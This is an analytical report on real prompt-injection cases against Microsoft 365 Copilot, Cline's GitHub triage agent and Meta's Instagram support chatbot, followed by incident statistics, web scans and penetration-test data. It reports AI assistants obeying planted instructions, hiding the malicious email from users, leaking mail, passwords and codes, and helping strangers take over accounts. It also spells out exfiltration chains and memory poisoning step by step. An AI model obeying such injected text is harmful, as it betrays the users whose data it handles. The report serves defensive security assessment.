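Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. It answers questions from the emails and files that the user can open. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal this data by sending one email. The flaw, named EchoLeak, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the industry's public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

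1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search puts the email into the model's input beside internal documents.
3. The model writes an answer that includes an image, and the image's web address contains confidential text from the input.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which delivers the text to the attacker's server.

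Copilot acted with the employee's permissions, and the employee did not have to click anything. The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A classifier searched incoming text for injected instructions, but the attacker had worded the email as a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a second format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any page on request. The attacker also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee saw at most a broken image.

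Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that both records describe the same attack, which requires no privileges and no action by the victim. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside mail. The patches also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Stripping is probably the weaker fix, because the harmful image was in Copilot's answer, and an attacker might still get Copilot to produce it by describing it in plain words. Keeping outside mail away from internal documents removes the combination that the attack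 needs, but Copilot then ignores some relevant mail.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of these earlier attacks, also in Copilot, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into a link as invisible characters. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

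### A font in a preview pane

In October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Copilot had gained a pane that previews web pages written by the model. The pane removed images, so Rehberger asked Copilot for other ways a page can load something from an outside server. Copilot suggested background images in style sheets, which worked, and later fonts, which worked in more places because the list of approved addresses for fonts was looser.

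In the demonstration, a user opens a shared Word document and types a greeting. Text in the document makes the model search the mailbox for a particular email, write a page whose font address contains the email's contents, and open the preview. The program then requests the font from the attacker's server. Copilot again has the user's permissions, so the attacker could have asked for any email, file or chat message the user can see.

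Rehberger combined this outlet with Copilot's memory, using the document about Albert Einstein that Chang and colleagues classify. The rule stored in memory instructed Copilot to put any password or code the user mentioned into such a page. A user who had summarised the document once could therefore leak a password later in an unrelated conversation. Memory was on by default. The only sign of a change was a small "Memory updated" note under the user's message, and according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, such changes left no entry in the audit log.

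Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025. Rehberger thinks the fix consisted of more training and more blocking of incoming content, which would mean it changed how Copilot handles text. Microsoft closed the font outlet on 5 March 2026, four and a half months after the first report, but left Copilot's permissions unchanged. Rehberger considers the outlet the only part of the system where a vendor can realistically enforce anything, because Copilot is meant to read the user's mail and documents, including text from outside.

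STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists this flaw, CVE-2026-24299, as Critical on Microsoft's scale but medium on CVSS, with a score of 5.3. The CVSS score is lower because the attack is complex and requires user interaction. The score also includes no impact on data integrity, which is odd for an attack that can rewrite an assistant's memory. Rehberger filed five separate reports, so the rating may cover only the leak.

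### A link that writes the user's request

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published a third Copilot attack, this one on the version that searches company data. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address with a search query attached. When a user clicked the link, Copilot ran the query as a prompt. An attacker could therefore write a prompt, send the link by email or chat, and have Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address.

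Two long-known kinds of web flaw allowed the data to leak. Copilot neutralised markup in its answer only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing. The browser allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose image search then fetched the picture from the attacker's server. Subject lines often contain security codes, so even this small leak could help an attacker take over other accounts.

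SearchLeak also gets around defences that treat documents as untrusted. The planted text arrives as the user's input, so a system that marks outside content would leave it unmarked, and CaMeL would process it as the trusted request.

Varonis reports that Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) gives Microsoft's score as 6.5, or medium, because the victim has to click. Both may be right, since Microsoft also gave the font flaw a Critical label and a medium score. An assessor who reports only the label or only the score could make the same flaw look urgent or routine. Taler says that Microsoft has patched the attack chain but doesn't specify which of the three links it broke. Breaking any one would have been enough, because the attack needs all three.

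Rehberger reported the earliest flaw of this type to Microsoft in 2023, in Bing Chat. Since then Microsoft has closed these outlets:

| Outlet | Product | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Image address containing the data | Bing Chat | 2023 |
| Link containing invisible characters | Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 2024 |
| Image, fetched through a Teams service | Microsoft 365 Copilot | May 2025 |
| Font in a previewed page | Microsoft 365 Copilot | March 2026 |
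| Image, fetched through Bing's image search | Copilot Enterprise Search | By June 2026 |

Microsoft says it uses ordinary code to block known ways of leaking data, looks for variants of every reported flaw, and designs its products so that a successful injection does no harm. Judging from the table, variants are hard to list in advance, because any new feature that displays something may also load something, and any approved address may turn out to forward requests. Rehberger recommends a measure that Google and OpenAI already use: the assistant opens an address on its own only if the address is already in a public search index, which an address made up to carry stolen text wouldn't be. Small amounts of data can still leak despite this check.

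A forgotten outlet would matter less in the shop's redesigned assistant, whose session holds only the sender's own record.

### Cline's issue triage

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, says it has 5 million installations. From 21 December 2025, an automated job on GitHub passed every new issue (a bug report or request) in the project to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) shows how a stranger could have used this job to publish a malicious version of Cline.

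1. Anyone with a GitHub account opens an issue, and the job copies the title into the agent's prompt.
2. The title persuades the agent, which can run shell commands, to install a software package from outside.
3. Installing the package runs the attacker's code inside the job.
4. The code replaces files in a cache that the project's other jobs also use.
5. At night, the job that publishes Cline's test version loads those files. It holds the tokens for publishing, which the attacker's code can now copy.

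The agent's GitHub token was restricted, and the only secret it could reach directly was the model's API key. But it could reach the publishing tokens through the shared cache. Those tokens also worked for the regular version of Cline, because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher or the package, which both versions share. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project, stopping once outside code ran, and the agent followed the injected instructions every time.

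Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without an answer from the team, and published on 9 February. The same day, Cline removed the triage job, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache, and replaced its credentials. These repairs address the privileges and the route to the tokens. Cline did not try to filter issue titles. Its replies to Khan contain no severity rating.

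But Cline had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February somebody used the exposed one to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed the personal AI assistant OpenClaw on users' machines. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who judged the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start it. Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026).

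The Cline case is the only one of the four in which an outsider is known to have done damage, but prompt injection has not been proven to be the cause. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but not the only possible one.

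A GitHub issue can also do harm through an agent that has no shell. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on the connector between AI agents and GitHub. A user asks an agent to deal with an issue in a public project, and text in the issue directs the agent to the user's private projects. The agent then publishes what it finds there in a proposed code change that anyone can read. The attack exploits the user's access to private code and leaks that code through an ordinary GitHub feature.

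### Instagram's missing email check

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* lists the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora among the targets. In a video of the attack, the hacker asks the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sends a code to the new address, the hacker types it into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appears.

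The attack on Meta's chatbot looks like direct prompt injection, and Schneier's conclusion in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) would fit that classification. He wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that nobody can block all such tactics as a class and chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for the job. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as an injection because the attackers had not disguised anything, and a customer with a new email address might write the same message.

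Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the attack to a bug in a separate part of the code. The system was supposed to send a reset link only to the address on the account, but it didn't check that the addresses matched and sent the link to whatever address the attacker gave. Meta writes that the support tool itself "functioned as intended". Meta has reason to blame a bug rather than an unreliable chatbot, and its letter describes reset links, whereas the video shows a new address and a code. Still, both versions of the attack depend on the system accepting an address unrelated to the account.

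Meta shut down the assistant on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the links already sent and made the affected users log in again. It promised to fix the comparison before bringing the assistant back. The Decoder later reported that at least 20,225 accounts were affected over nearly seven weeks. It had first reported that the attackers got around two-factor authentication, but according to Meta's letter, they could log in only to accounts whose owners hadn't turned it on.

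Engineers who took this for prompt injection would add a filter or a stricter system prompt. The filter would not catch a polite request to change an email address, and the code would still lack the comparison, leaving the flaw for someone else to find. Schneier is right that no one can block every wording, but the wording doesn't matter if the code only sends reset links to an address that was already on the account. A reader's comment under Schneier's post suggests this restriction and adds that the model should never handle the reset token. People who have lost access to their old mailbox would then need another way to prove who they are.

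*As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, a penetration tester's report from Praetorian, describes a company chatbot with a missing authorization check and weak refusals. Requests to the chatbot included an account number, and the server never checked whether it belonged to the logged-in user. Praetorian tried the numbers 1 to 57, five times each, and obtained summaries of many other users' conversations. The chatbot refused plain requests for the history but gave it out when the tester asked for an analysis instead. A team that had read only the transcripts might have tightened the refusals and left the missing check in place. Praetorian argues that injection testing would not have revealed the flaw without an examination of how the application connects to the model.

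### Which step would have found it

The assessment steps described so far would each have exposed some of these flaws.

| Case | Listing inputs | Marking trust boundaries | Testing the outlet | Scanning the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No, Microsoft already filtered incoming mail | Partly | Yes, if the test includes services that forward requests | Unlikely |
| Fonts and memory | Partly, for memory | Yes, for memory | Yes | Unlikely |
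| SearchLeak | Yes, the query in the link | Partly | Yes, if the test watches the answer as it appears | Possibly |
| Cline | Yes, the issue title | Yes, if the diagram includes the cache | Yes, by trying the agent's tools by hand | Yes |
| Instagram | No | Partly | Yes, by requesting a link to a strange address | Possibly |

Testing the outlet works best, and the tester doesn't have to fool the model first. For Copilot, the tester could write an answer by hand that contains every kind of content a browser may load from outside, display it in Word, Outlook and the other programs, and watch for network requests. Rehberger found that the approved addresses differed between these programs, so a pass in one program doesn't show that the others are safe. A test like the hand-written refund call for Ben's order would have caught the Instagram flaw.

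A test for data leaks finds only those that pass through channels the tester is monitoring. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent collect data from the user's Gmail account and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from the provider's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's network would have recorded it. In another case that Chang and colleagues classify, the model only wrote text. The Mac's Terminal program, which few people would have included in a diagram of an AI application, read part of that text as a command sequence and sent other customers' data out in a network request.

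Scanning would have been most useful for Cline. Within a few lines, the job's configuration file copied the issue title into the prompt, let anyone trigger the agent and gave it a shell. Khan notes that Aikido Security, which sells code scanning, had already published this exact pattern. SearchLeak is harder for a scanner, because a search page is supposed to pass the user's query to the model, and a reviewer would probably dismiss the alarm. The list of inputs records who can write each one, and for the query that would be anyone who can send the user a link.

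Reading the files isn't always enough either. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher inserted commands in invisible characters into a set of instructions for Claude, copied from a collection that OpenAI maintains. Someone who opens the file sees only good security advice. A program that lists invisible characters would have found the commands at once.

Marking the trust boundary for EchoLeak would have shown that outside mail and internal documents entered the same model input. Microsoft almost certainly knew this, since it had built a classifier for that mail. A threat model can show such a risk, but the company still has to decide whether to give up a feature because of it. For Cline, a trust boundary diagram would have helped if it included the cache. Under NCC Group's method, the assessor asks what an attacker in the model's place could reach. A security engineer who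 knows GitHub would have answered that someone with a shell in the model's job could reach the cache and then the publishing tokens.

Companies that use Copilot could have done little of this themselves. They can't read its code, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without any action on their part. Their administrators can limit what a successful attack would reach by labelling sensitive files and keeping Copilot from summarising them.

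### Hindsight

All of these judgements are made in hindsight. A tester examining Copilot's answers in late 2024 might well have tried an ordinary outside link, seen the filter remove it and recorded a pass. A test finished in summer 2025 couldn't have covered the preview pane, which appeared only that September or October. The outlets for leaked data are easier to predict as a group than individually. By 2025, leaks through loaded images were familiar enough that any tester should have looked for them, but not necessarily for leaks through fonts.

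A flaw can also remain unfixed after it is reported. Khan reported the one in Cline privately, through Cline's channel for such reports, and the job kept running for more than five weeks. An assessor's report could have gone unanswered too.

Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, partly because attackers who succeed quietly don't report what they did. Researchers look where they expect a bounty, an audience or customers. Microsoft 365 Copilot offers all three, so the large number of reports about it doesn't show that it is less safe than its competitors. Varonis and Praetorian sell security services and choose which findings to publish. Chang and colleagues picked their six cases because the attacks differed from one another, and say that the selection isn't a survey.

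Above all, these reports can't show how often an assessment step works. Measuring that would require a comparison with products whose teams tested the outlets through which data could leak before release. Nobody writes a case report about a flaw that the team found and fixed at that stage. If the test found nothing and the product has never leaked data, an outsider can't tell whether the test was thorough or no one has attacked the product yet.

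## Incident counts, penetration-test records and surveys

Published cases show how an injection can do harm, but not how often it does. Several organisations, most of which sell security products or services, have tried to measure this using incident databases, scans of the web and records of paid tests.

### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk, and 6,639 of the records (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that for the first time in three years of making the list, there was enough data to influence the ranking.

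OWASP bases only a quarter of the ranking on incidents because the list is a consensus product, and if they counted for more, one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. It considers a quarter enough to move an entry when the practitioners' opinions differ widely from the incident data.

Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. It would have lost that place if the incidents had been given enough extra weight, and the data don't determine what the weight should be. Invicti reports that misinformation ranked near the top by incident count but near the bottom in the vote, and it ended up seventh.

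### Why so few recorded injections

OWASP calls its explanation the "defense effect". Teams work hard to prevent injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", according to the OWASP document quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. This can happen because nobody files an incident when the shop's code rejects a refund call that a stranger's email triggered.

This explanation would fit almost any number, since a high count could be taken as evidence that injection is dangerous and a low one as evidence that teams are blocking it. It needs support from other evidence, such as many failed attacks or teams that promptly fix the injection flaws their testers find. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, any effect of defences must come mostly from limits outside the model.

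Under-reporting is another possible explanation. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many customers use, so a flaw in the shop's own assistant would normally get no entry. Victims may also notice nothing, since EchoLeak left at most a broken image on the employee's screen. But under-reporting affects every risk on the list, so it lowers prompt injection's rank only if injections are under-reported more than the other risks. They may well be, because people who act on a chatbot's false answer eventually find out, while people whose mailboxes have leaked often don't.

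Growth in a vulnerability database is also a poor guide to danger. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues from the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related entries in the public vulnerability catalogue for 2025, up 34.6% in a year. That number depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws as well as on how many flaws exist, and "AI-related" covers much more than prompt injection.

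Classification could matter even more. OWASP's ten entries include both causes, such as prompt injection, and effects, such as sensitive information disclosure. EchoLeak was both of these. The refund email is an injection that succeeds through excessive agency, and the malicious release of Cline could be filed under supply chain. If a classifier gives each record one label, a record that describes the harm in detail and the attack method only briefly will probably be filed under the harm. Such records would end up under sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, the two entries on which Invicti says the vote and the incident data agree best.

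The 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't classify may include more injections, because an entry that doesn't explain how the attacker got in is hard to classify. If all of them were injections, they would make up 14% of the corpus. A fairly easy test would be to draw a few hundred records at random and have two people note each record's cause and outcome separately. If prompt injection caused many of the incidents filed under other headings, its low rank is partly due to how the incidents were labelled.

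The remaining possibility is that practitioners overestimate the risk. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. Security staff see many demonstrations of injection at conferences, and some of them sell protection against it. Attackers may also have easier methods. Scanning the web for planted instructions is one way to find out how many attackers are trying injection.

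### Planted instructions on the open web

In April 2026 Google described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages every month. A program first looked for typical phrases, such as commands for a model to ignore its instructions. Because most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, Google needed a second step, in which its Gemini model classified whether each passage belonged to the page's own subject. People then checked the results.

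Most of the genuine injections were pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or notices meant to keep AI systems away. Google found a small number that were meant to steal data, and some commands that would delete the files on a user's machine. It judged the malicious ones unsophisticated and saw little use of techniques researchers had published in 2025.

Google reports that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but not what share was malicious. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would be a 32% increase, and chance could easily produce it.

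*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on data that the company's products collect. Attackers' most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. Unit 42 rates the last two as critical and high in severity, respectively, so at least 23.7% of the aims it counted were serious by its own scale.

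That scale rates severity only by what the text instructs an AI system to do. A hidden line on a British website telling AI systems to delete their database is therefore rated critical, although it will fail unless an agent reads it, obeys it and has a database to delete. Google found similar commands and thought most were experiments or pranks by individual site owners, so the same line could be a critical attack in one count and little more than a prank in the other.

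Unit 42's best example, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, is more serious. It contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. Whoever wrote it had money to gain and had gone to some trouble. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system. Its article also lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against these attacks.

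Neither company says how many pages it found, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give their own count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections. These were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million searched.

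Adding data from two search engines that index internet-facing servers brought the collection to 15,387 injections. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers.

| Scan | Pages with injections | What share looked malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not given | Not given; the malicious group grew 32% in three months |
| Unit 42 | Not given | At least 23.7% had an aim that Unit 42 rates high or critical |
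| Khodayari and colleagues | About 8 per million in Common Crawl | About 10% tried to manipulate a reputation; about 26% protected the site's content and 20% tried to identify AI visitors |

The percentages in the last row are approximate, and reputation manipulation is only a rough proxy for malice. It can include a café asking AI assistants for a good review, which is much less malicious than theft.

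Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Only 1.8% came from visitors, for example in forum comments. The visitor injections resemble the shop's delivery instructions, where an outsider writes into somebody else's system.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted texts work by having 13 models summarise pages containing them, in 5,200 runs. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of cases. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An agent that opened a million random pages would find about eight with an injection and, even at the 8% rate, would follow fewer than one on average.

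Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One used a page posing as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results, where an agent looking for help would find them.

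The scans also miss the kind of attack that worries the shop most, such as a polite note from "the refunds team", because all the scans that describe their method start from known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task directly, but they searched largely for phrases that do so. Nobody can scan private mailboxes this way, and Google's archive leaves out most social media.

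For the open web, the scans lend some support to the view that practitioners overestimate how often attackers currently use injection. The scans also show little sign of the stream of serious attempts that OWASP's defence effect would imply, though such attempts may be occurring in email.

### What penetration testers find

Penetration-test records come from applications that testers have deliberately attacked, so they don't depend on criminals taking an interest. The most detailed figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Its 2026 data covers tests for more than 2,700 organisations. Cobalt removed customers' details and gave the data to the Cyentia Institute for independent analysis, but Cobalt wrote the headlines, and a finding that AI applications are riskier than other software helps it sell tests.

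Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that testers rated 32% of their findings in AI applications as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports how many of those flaws customers fixed. The 2025 figures come from Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) and a company statement.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
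|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of AI findings | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk AI findings that customers fixed | 21% | 38.4% |
| The same for other software | 69% (all tests) | 77.3% (APIs, the interfaces between programs) |
| Typical time to fix, for AI findings that customers did fix | 19 days | 36 days |

The 32% is the share of findings rated high-risk. Suppose testers find 25 flaws in an ordinary web shop, three of them serious, and three flaws in a chatbot, one of them serious. The web shop has three times as many serious flaws, yet its high-risk share is 12% and the chatbot's is 33%. Cobalt's ratio of 2.7 therefore doesn't mean that AI applications contain 2.7 times as many serious flaws. Cobalt's press release *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* wrongly states that 32% of tests found serious flaws. It would be more useful for an assessor to know how often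 a test of an AI application finds at least one serious flaw, but Cobalt's headline numbers don't include that figure.

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the large gap in repairs mostly to flaws in the models themselves, which customers often can't fix. The gap may also exist partly because AI applications are a new kind of target, so many of the findings may be recent and their owners may have had less time to fix them. Injection findings are also hard to classify as fixed. A tester can still steer the model after an organization has limited the damage and a named person has accepted the remaining risk, so the finding may stay open indefinitely.

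Cobalt sees the longer repair time as progress, because it believes teams have moved from easy fixes to harder ones. The higher share of repairs fits that explanation, but slower teams could also explain the 36 days. Only a comparison of similar flaws in both years could show which explanation is right. Cobalt also rounds in its own favour. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) says that two out of three high-risk AI flaws go unresolved, but the figure is 61.6%.

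In the 2026 data, prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of findings in AI applications, more than any other type. In the 2024 tests it ranked third at 11.5%, behind SQL injection at 19.4% and insecure handling of the model's output at 14.5%. Prompt injection may have become more common, or testers may have started looking harder for it. AI applications can also have older types of flaws, and a test that only tries to manipulate the model will miss those in the database code.

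These numbers fit poorly with OWASP's explanation. Cobalt's customers pay for security tests and so probably take more care than most, yet their testers find injection more than anything else, and the customers leave most of the serious AI flaws unfixed. If defences were the main reason for the low incident count, testers should have more trouble getting through. It seems more likely that many exploitable applications exist and that attackers either ignore them or succeed without leaving a public record. The comparison is imperfect because a tester may report an injection that only produces an odd answer, which no incident database would list. OWASP could also reply that its explanation concerns mature teams, and that Cobalt's customers include many others.

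### How many organisations test

In a 2025 survey of 450 security professionals commissioned by Cobalt, 66% said that their organisation regularly assessed the security of its products that use generative AI. According to the press release from the same year, 95% of firms had run penetration tests on such applications in the past year. Both figures can be true if many firms had tested once but did not test regularly.

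The survey question behind the 66% covered "regular security assessments, including penetration testing". A respondent could say yes because of a penetration test, a code review or a short threat-modeling session, so the figure is weak evidence of how common any one of them is. It also doesn't show that the assessments took place before release.

Some of the breakdowns rest on very few people. Cobalt reports that only 33% of respondents in education test regularly, half the average. Its other percentages for that sector are 67% and 100%, a pattern that would appear if three people had answered.

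Survey results also depend on who answers. In the 2026 survey, 57% of senior leaders said that their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the repairs agreed. A figure for testing that includes leaders' answers could likewise be too high. The survey also found that 60% of teams want to be better at testing LLMs, which is unsurprising but also favours companies that sell such tests.

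Many companies buy the AI features they use from vendors, and so never test them. Lagonsin (2026) writes in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 86% of the organisations in Cobalt's survey deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing. The figure covers all software, not only AI, but it would include an assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot.

In the same survey, 19% of organisations said they had had a security incident involving an LLM in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The true share could be anywhere from 19% to 56%, depending on how many in the last two groups had an incident. Cobalt attributes 44% of the incidents to staff using AI tools without approval, for instance by pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot. Testing the organisations' own products would not have prevented these. If each affected organisation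 had one incident, about 11% of those surveyed had one involving approved AI, and an unknown share of those incidents involved prompt injection.

### The missing link to later incidents

Cobalt's data come closest to evidence that testing helps. Organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as those that test occasionally or to satisfy a compliance rule. Cobalt attributes the difference to how the organisations work, not to their budgets, but an organisation that sets up continuous testing has probably also hired people to act on the results. The comparison also measures speed of repair, and none of these records compares later incidents at organisations that assessed their AI applications with those at organisations that didn't.

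A simple survey comparison of incident counts at organisations that test more and those that test less would be biased in opposite directions, with no way to tell which bias was larger. Careful organisations test more and probably also have fewer incidents for other reasons, which would make testing look more effective than it is. They also keep better logs and so notice more of their incidents, which would make testing look harmful.

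A fairer study would use a company that has more AI applications than its testers can assess at once. Some applications would have to wait anyway, so the company could choose the order at random. The first half would get a threat model, a code review and a penetration test before release, and the second half would get them a year later. Every application would need the same logging from the start, and someone who didn't know which group an application was in would decide what counted as an incident.

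The main obstacle is size. Let p₁ be the share of applications with an incident in the untested group and p₂ the share in the tested group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

applications.

| Outcome | Without assessment | With assessment | Applications in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
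| Incident within a year | 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| Incident within a year | 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| Successful attack by independent testers | 50% | 30% | About 90 |

The rates are invented, though the 10% is near what Cobalt's survey suggests for organisations. Few companies run 860 AI applications, so an insurer or a cloud provider with many customers would be better placed to run the study.

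The design in the last row uses a second round of attacks instead of incidents. Six months after release, testers not involved in the first assessment would attack all the applications, adapting their attempts as they went. This design would need about 180 applications, and its results wouldn't depend on whether criminals attacked them that year. It would show whether assessed applications are harder to break into, but not whether their owners lose less money.
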